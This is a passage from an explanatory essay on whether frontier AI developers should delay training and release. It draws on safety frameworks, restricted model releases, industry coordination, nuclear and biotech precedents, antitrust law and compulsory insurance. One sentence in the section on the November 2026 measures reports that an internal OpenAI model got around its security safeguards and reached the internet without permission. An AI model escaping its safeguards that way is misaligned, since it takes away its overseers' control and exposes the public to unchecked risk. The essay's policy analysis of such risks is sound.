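The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) may be more useful, because they show who could overrule a delay. The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A company that the founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Outside shareholders who wanted an earlier release could complain or sell their shares, but they could not replace the board. This structure protects management from investor pressure, whether management is cautious or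 reckless.

### Rehearsals for a public revolt

On 9 October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

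OpenAI replied that its teams discuss a range of scenarios as part of "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The report relies heavily on unnamed sources. Curi notes that many companies plan for disasters, so the exercises alone don't show that executives think a revolt is likely.

The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and then move quickly to shut AI down. They expected several obstacles: lawmakers who understood little about AI, an economy that depended on building data centres, and open-weight models that nobody could recall. A Democratic aide was less sure that Congress would be too divided to act, noting that the parties had cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic.

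Most of the planning concerned Congress. According to Curi, the companies were hurrying to educate its members in order to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. A developer can protect itself from a backlash by slowing down to make a disaster less likely, or by influencing legislators to make the political reaction milder, which may be cheaper.

Successful lobbying also gives companies less reason to wait. If it halved the cost of restrictions in the previous section's worked example, the best delay would fall from 4.7 months to 4.0, even though a failure would hurt the public just as much. A law written in advance by people who understand AI might still be better for everyone than one written in a panic, provided companies use their influence to make it more precise and not just weaker.

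### What the safety frameworks require

A developer's safety framework is the closest thing to a public rule for when it will delay its work. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies have revised their frameworks several times since, and all three now make some allowance for what competitors do.

| Framework | What triggers a delay or halt | What happens if rivals are less careful |
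|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic need not pause if it is not ahead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" capability holds up release until safeguards are ready, and a "Critical" one halts development until OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level", and release waits until the company judges its safeguards adequate | Google DeepMind's use of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

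Anthropic's framework has changed the most. In the original version, Anthropic promised never to train a more capable model without first guaranteeing that adequate safety measures were in place. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with the two conditions in the table. According to the newsletter Memorandum, independent evaluators considered these conditions much harder to meet. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

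This reasoning is sound for a company that is far behind, since its pause would hardly slow the field. It is less convincing when several companies are close together, because each can say that it isn't clearly in the lead, and then none has to stop. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead.

OpenAI attached more conditions to its exception. It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not rule it out, because each company could lower its safeguards to just above those of a weaker rival.

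Whether such an exception makes sense depends on the danger. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, a second model with weaker filters adds less harm than the first. But a company's own agents are no less likely to escape because a rival is careless. The danger to the field falls between these cases. A careless rival may bring on restrictions regardless of what other companies do, but the other losses can still justify a delay.

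All three frameworks are about the severity of direct harm, and none treats damage to the industry's reputation or the prospect of new regulation as a reason to delay. OpenAI's, for example, covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The accident at Three Mile Island and the death of Jesse Gelsinger would both have fallen far below that threshold. A company could follow its framework and still release a model that killed a few people in a frightening way and turned the public against all its competitors.

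California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers may change their frameworks at any time, as long as they publish and explain the changes. These rules give a company a reason to promise less at the start if it expects to be tempted to break its commitments.

### Models that companies held back before 2026

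OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was the first well-known case of a company withholding a language model because of possible misuse. In February 2019, OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI worked with outside researchers who studied how convincing the text was and whether extremists could use it. It also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output.

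OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it might be wrong. It wanted researchers to start discussing when to withhold a model, before models became really dangerous. In that sense it was acting partly for the field, though many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In August two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI's restraint could no longer protect much.

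Google showed its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public to protect the company's reputation. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, executives told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because mistakes would hurt its reputation more. Two months later, it hurriedly announced a rival chatbot, Bard. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Google had good reason to worry about its reputation, but it stopped holding back once a competitor's chatbot succeeded.

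Anthropic's first important delay came closer to caution meant to protect the whole field. It had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it wanted more safety testing and partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. By the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT had an enormous lead in users. The delay may have given the field a few more months before the race began, and it probably put Anthropic at a large commercial disadvantage.

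In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Researchers trained a version of it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even this version fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold, so the company released the model on 5 August. The delay was short, had a definite purpose, and came before a release that OpenAI could not reverse.

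### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group of companies. The model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to fix it before attackers had a similar tool. A week later OpenAI limited its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted customers.

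*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries. The company warned that within 6 to 12 months many other developers might have equally capable models and might release them without similar safeguards. Restricting access was therefore a way to use a limited head start.

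The formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* can be used to roughly estimate the value of such a head start. If attackers would need nine months on average to obtain a similar model, and defenders need two months on average for repairs, a six-month head start gives the defenders an 80% chance of finishing first. The two-month figure is a guess, and repairs in hospitals or water companies may take far longer. If repairs took a year on average, the chance would be 30%.

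Attackers don't always need the best model. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial companies in which a hacker allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker used Anthropic's Claude Code only for help finding places to sell the data.

Restricting Mythos probably cost Anthropic less than it appears. Large companies were among the customers most willing to pay for it, and Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The case still comes close to proportionate caution, because Anthropic identified a particular danger, gave the model first to the people who could reduce that danger, and widened access in steps.

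### The measures of 30 November 2026

The measures Amodei announced on 30 November included a delay of at least six weeks in Anthropic's pretraining, from November to January, and an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses new frontier models for capabilities research. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei stressed that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's delay. But the delay put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage because OpenAI, its closest competitor, had lost time too.

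In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that a six-week delay by Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. These statements can both be true, because Amodei was describing how much of its lead Anthropic might give up, while the forecasters were estimating how much time everyone else would gain.

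One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues while the large training run waits. Researchers can keep improving their methods, so the model that starts training in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. Other developers also continue their work during the delay.

Even so, the number of days does not measure all of the benefit. Anthropic is using some of the time to protect the next model's weights, and if that prevents their theft, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. Nobody outside the company can yet judge how much the work has achieved.

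Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. A third pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal break between projects.

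The pause on general release fits the idea of proportionate caution better than the training delay does, because it ends when Anthropic achieves a particular result, better filters. The danger is that Anthropic alone decides when the filters are good enough, and it loses sales while the pause lasts.

The 14-day wait is short, but it affects the part of the business that Anthropic told investors it could not do without. Lotz describes it as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Two weeks is long enough to test a new model before it starts helping to design the next one, but not to understand a problem that the tests reveal. The wait will therefore do little unless the company is prepared to extend it.

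### Does one company's caution spread?

Amodei says Anthropic reduces the danger from all developers through a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to copy them. He does not present these steps as a way to protect the industry from a backlash. When recruits join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

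If Amodei is right, free riding is a smaller problem than the simple examples suggest. A careful company would win staff and customers from careless ones, which would offset part of the disadvantage of being careful. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company's success makes the world safer. He accepts that leading the field also speeds it up.

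Mowshowitz (2026) mainly disputes that last point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to be careful but also to race towards superintelligence, for which he considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate". A company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, though he thinks the example is then less powerful. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

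Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure.

The history of the three frameworks partly supports both men. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's, as Amodei's theory predicts. But Anthropic later dropped its strictest promise because its competitors had not made the same one, so they influenced Anthropic too. Holding Claude back in 2022 didn't persuade OpenAI to hold back ChatGPT. OpenAI did restrict its release of GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos, but it may not have been following Anthropic's example, because it had set up its programme for vetted customers two months earlier.

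## Can competing developers slow down together?

All three leading developers leave themselves room to continue if their rivals don't stop. An agreement could remove that excuse by assuring each company that the others were slowing down too. But promises alone may not be enough to assure them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) notes that tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, yet no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. Other industries have tried to create that confidence with inspections, insurance and pressure from colleagues.

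### Why rivals cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

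A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The teams' choice of safety level depends on what they know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if that exceeds 1. Extra rivals make every team less careful. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

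If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends only on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, *Δ*. The leader's safety level can be no higher than *Δ*/*e*, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by reducing its own safety and overtaking it. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

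| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

Information makes this race more dangerous. A leader that sees a rival close behind takes big risks, and the safer races, where the runner-up is far behind, don't offset those risks because an AI can't be more than 100% safe. Reducing enmity (*e*) between teams helps a great deal. With five teams that have no information, halving *e* lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to zero.

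The percentages are only illustrations. The model has a single race with one winner, while real developers release new models every few months, lose customers when a product fails, and can respond if a rival breaks a promise. But the finding about information is relevant to any agreement. Frontier developers publish their test scores, so they are closest to the bottom row of the table. Agreeing to share even more about their progress, without limiting that progress, could make them race harder. Sharing safety methods doesn't have this drawback, since it makes it easier for everyone to be cautious.

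### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees tells its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

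Every year or two, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks to watch the staff at work, list problems and grade the plant. Some of the inspectors work for other utilities, so they know what good practice looks like and take useful ideas home. INPO keeps its reports confidential, partly so that staff will speak freely.

The grades matter because other utilities and their shared insurer see them. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president told the chief executives how every plant had done, and those with bad grades had to face colleagues whose businesses they were endangering. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

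Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top two executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC. Utilities knew that if they ignored their peers, the NRC might intervene, and it could close their plants.

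American plants improved a lot after 1979. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, and reactors went from producing less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules. The inspections also didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the near miss in 1985, found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The acid had been leaking for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

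AI companies would find INPO's system harder to copy. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so they could show their weaknesses to one another without losing customers. Safety was also profitable, because a plant that rarely breaks down sells more electricity. INPO never asked a utility to generate less power or build fewer plants, whereas an AI slowdown would require companies to hold back the product they sell.

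### A chemical industry programme without penalties

Chemical companies made similar promises under an industry programme called Responsible Care, with little to enforce them. Their trade association required members to adopt the programme's principles and codes of practice. But in the 1990s members assessed their own progress without having to get it checked by outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

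In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results by comparing toxic emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants, using US government records from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox thought the programme had attracted companies that wanted its good name without doing the work, a form of free riding that a shared reputation encourages.

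The programme may have done better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it had made accidents at members' plants about two-thirds less likely. If both findings are right, members neglected slow pollution, which the public rarely notices, and worked harder to prevent explosions and leaks, which make the news and frighten neighbours. If AI companies behaved the same way, they might cooperate to prevent visible disasters but neglect harms that build up gradually. In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification.

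### The biologists' pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the two kinds of experiment that worried them most, and as far as anybody knows, everyone did.

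The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that a few experiments should wait but that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. They also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules from 1979 as experience showed that the danger was smaller than feared.

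The pause gave scientists time to write rules before an accident or a frightened legislature could force rules on them. Even so, Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976. The following year, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

Several conditions made the pause easy to keep. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public money that the NIH could withhold. Scientists who broke the pause could not publish their results without admitting it. The letter covered only particular experiments, so researchers could do other work in the meantime, and it led to a meeting where they could lift the pause. Most importantly, hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Genentech, one of the first companies to use it commercially, did not open until 1976.

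Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but most of the other conditions are missing. Companies don't have to publish their methods, they depend on private investors, and a delay of a few months can cost them billions of dollars in sales. An AI pause is most likely to hold if developers follow the 1974 example where they can, by limiting the pause to a short list of dangerous work and stating in advance what would end it.

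### What AI companies have agreed so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the oldest joint body in frontier AI, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members fund safety research and compare ways of testing models, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Forum is made up of companies from the industry it covers, but it doesn't inspect its members as INPO does, and it can't stop a member from releasing a model.

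*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a joint statement by employees of the competing companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. Each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", so the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole field. Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

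The statement asked only for the option to slow down, not for anyone to do so yet, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reported that critics accused the signatories of being naive about China, seeking rules that would favour their own companies, and asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last complaint is fair to a chief executive but less so to an ordinary researcher, who can't stop a company by resigning. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, partly accepted that complaint. He signed, but wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

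Amodei's September essay proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can check its promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
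3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because nobody will trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Huamani reported that OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising to admit them. By November, Anthropic's evaluators had begun work. They can report broken promises, but so far a report would damage only the company's reputation, and the company could presumably ask them to leave.

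In the second essay, Amodei asked for laws that would turn such promises into duties. He named five principles: requirements to assess risks, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself entirely without people, and pacing of the whole frontier. A company could satisfy the first three, which concern how carefully it works, and still move as fast as it liked. Any slowdown therefore depends on the last two, which are also the hardest to define and measure.

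Other executives had ideas about who should do the checking. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body to test models for dangers to national security. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business, and that is supervised by a government agency. Responsible Care had neither penalties nor a regulator. Elon Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model. They would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also gain from exaggerating them if that delayed a rival. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported careful pacing but objected to "a handful of entities" controlling it.

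On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for signs of hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members receive all the reports.

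Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to a summer of safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

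The accord got its first deadlines in December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. These steps are improvements if the companies carry them out. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client and cannot stop a release even after finding a serious fault.

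Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which French president Emmanuel Macron's office published on 9 November. The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to the version the Dutch government posted as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised ways to shut models down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

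| Attempt | Who joined | What binds them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta | Membership, which is voluntary | No outside inspectors |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | 1,171 individuals, with endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing, since it is a request to government | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company's public promise | Outside evaluators, such as METR |
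| Amodei's other steps and five principles, September and November 2026 | No formal members, though Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the general idea | Nothing until governments pass laws or reach agreements | Evaluators and governments, if adopted |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | A voluntary promise to the president | Internal teams, auditors whom the companies hire, and board committees |
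| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | A declaration without deadlines | Outside testers "where appropriate" |

None of these agreements commits a company to delay a model. The companies have mostly agreed to monitor and test, which is worth doing and costs much less than waiting. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety organization, also began with inspections, but that industry had a regulator that could close a plant.

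### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Companies avoid promising one another a delay partly because doing so might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Five carmakers that agreed to sell fewer cars couldn't defend the agreement by arguing that the roads were too crowded. An agreement by AI companies to develop and release fewer models looks similar.

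Good intentions may not protect developers who agree to slow down from antitrust liability. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, whose failures could hurt people who never bought anything from them. But the companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by states even if the federal government chose not to act.

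The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. *Coordinated Pausing* describes several versions of a scheme in which a failed test triggers the pause. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal contract to pause together carries the most legal risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers that easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would make companies trust a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

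The first lawsuit came on 18 September, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also point to the employees' letter, and they say a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money.

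The plaintiffs' case is narrower than it sounds, because they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation. It also looks weak on the facts, because the executives said a slowdown would be good without specifying who would delay what, or for how long. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behavior by companies is not enough to show that they agreed to it. Even so, the suit could make executives more cautious about discussing a real agreement, and it gives Anthropic a legal reason to describe its delay in November as its own decision.

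Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. They may both be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. With fairly little legal risk, companies can already share alignment research, warn one another about attacks and agree on how to test models. They need the government's help to agree on when to train or release a model.

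In September, Congress looked unlikely to help. Senator Hawley, who wanted stricter rules for AI, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He favours a narrow arrangement for cooperation on safety, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion, and he thinks new guidance from regulators would help.

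Antitrust guidance could help a good deal. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission say they will weigh the benefits of honest safety research instead of condemning it automatically. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats joint testing, shared information and pooled resources as ways to reduce catastrophic risks. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the courts that hear their cases. A law that required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger would be legally safer for the companies, since obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. Some bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, which could achieve much the same thing without any agreement among rivals.

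### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes another way to make companies watch one another. Governments would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The existing insurance market would still cover ordinary risks, such as a chatbot quoting a customer the wrong price.

Insurance might make a developer more careful. In an invented example, a company worth $40 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage to other people. A safety programme would halve that chance for $300 million a year. Without insurance, the company can lose only the $40 billion it is worth, so the programme saves it an average of $200 million a year, less than it costs. With full insurance priced at the expected damage, the programme cuts the annual premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so the company buys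 the programme.

The example works only if the insurer can tell that the programme has halved the risk. If the premium is the same either way, the company saves nothing, and insurance makes it less careful because someone else pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting customers, leaving them to pay the first part of any loss, or refusing cover to those that ignore safety rules. Trout's argument depends on these efforts outweighing the moral hazard, and he accepts that they sometimes don't. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information.

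He therefore wants a single specialised insurer, which would have no need to undercut anyone. A mutual would also give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, since they would all pay for one member's disaster. He would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because it would then be monitoring itself with its own money.

American nuclear operators already share losses in this way. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys insurance for its own plant. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to a fixed amount for each of its reactors. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. An accident at one plant can therefore hurt every operator's finances as well as its reputation.

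The most obvious difficulty with insuring frontier AI is pricing. Car insurers learn from millions of crashes, but frontier AI has never caused a catastrophe, so nobody knows whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.01%. An insurer could still compare companies and charge the most careless one more, much as INPO grades nuclear plants without knowing the exact chance of a meltdown. This would give companies a reason to be more careful even if premiums were too high or too low overall. The insurer would also need inspectors who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies it would insure.

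A mutual with only five or six members might also lack the money to cover a major loss. If each of six developers contributed $10 billion, the fund could pay $60 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears. A government guarantee could fill the gap, but taxpayers would bear much of the risk and the companies would have less reason to reduce it.

Mandatory insurance also raises political objections. It creates an industry that profits from the mandate and will lobby to keep it, and legislators might decide that insured companies need no further rules. Insurance would be a poor substitute for regulation in the worst cases, because a payment can't undo deaths and no insurer could cover human extinction. It also compensates victims, but not rival developers who lose business to a ban. A mutual insurer therefore makes more sense alongside a regulator,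 as in the nuclear industry, where INPO, the insurers and the NRC all monitor the same plants.

### Companies and countries that stay outside

Companies have been most willing to join agreements that require little of them. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, but Zuckerberg refused to take part in a coordinated slowdown. Neither Meta nor Google signed the Paris Call. Nvidia also signed the White House accord, while its chief executive was arguing that the market needed no new rules.

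A coalition can reduce the danger to the field even if some developers don't join. As an invented example, suppose six developers each have a 1% chance of causing a major failure in a year, so the chance that at least one does is 5.9%. If all six halve their risk, it falls to 3.0%. If five halve theirs and the sixth changes nothing, it falls to 3.5%. The outsider may gain customers and become more reckless, but its own risk would have to rise above about 3.5% before the agreement made a major failure more likely. That could happen if the members slowed down so much that most of their customers left. Members can therefore take modest precautions without everyone's consent, but a long pause needs nearly all the serious competitors to take part.

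Countries are harder to bring in than companies. Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call. A purely American agreement could last only as long as the American lead, which Amodei wants to protect with export controls on advanced chips. He thinks a coordinated slowdown within the United States could give researchers time without losing that lead. Chinese officials could reasonably see this plan as an attempt to keep China behind, which would raise what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity.

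Nuclear operators cooperated across a similar divide. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, they set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled partly on INPO, and held its founding meeting in Moscow. Soviet and American operators joined, and engineers from each side began visiting the other's plants. No regulator backed the association, and its inspections were less demanding than INPO's. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member, and after the 2011 accident the association decided to inspect plants more often.

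The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents to each other. The hotline might stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but neither government can use it to check whether the other's developers have slowed down. They would need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators in each other's laboratories, or at least inspectors in each other's largest data centres.

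## Is protecting the field a good reason for caution?

Even if competing developers managed to slow down together, the public would have reason to ask what they were protecting. A company can protect its industry by preventing disasters, but also by hiding them or blocking rules that people need. Some critics think a small disaster would be good for AI, and others suspect that companies warn of danger because doing so is good for business.

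### Hiding failures instead of preventing them

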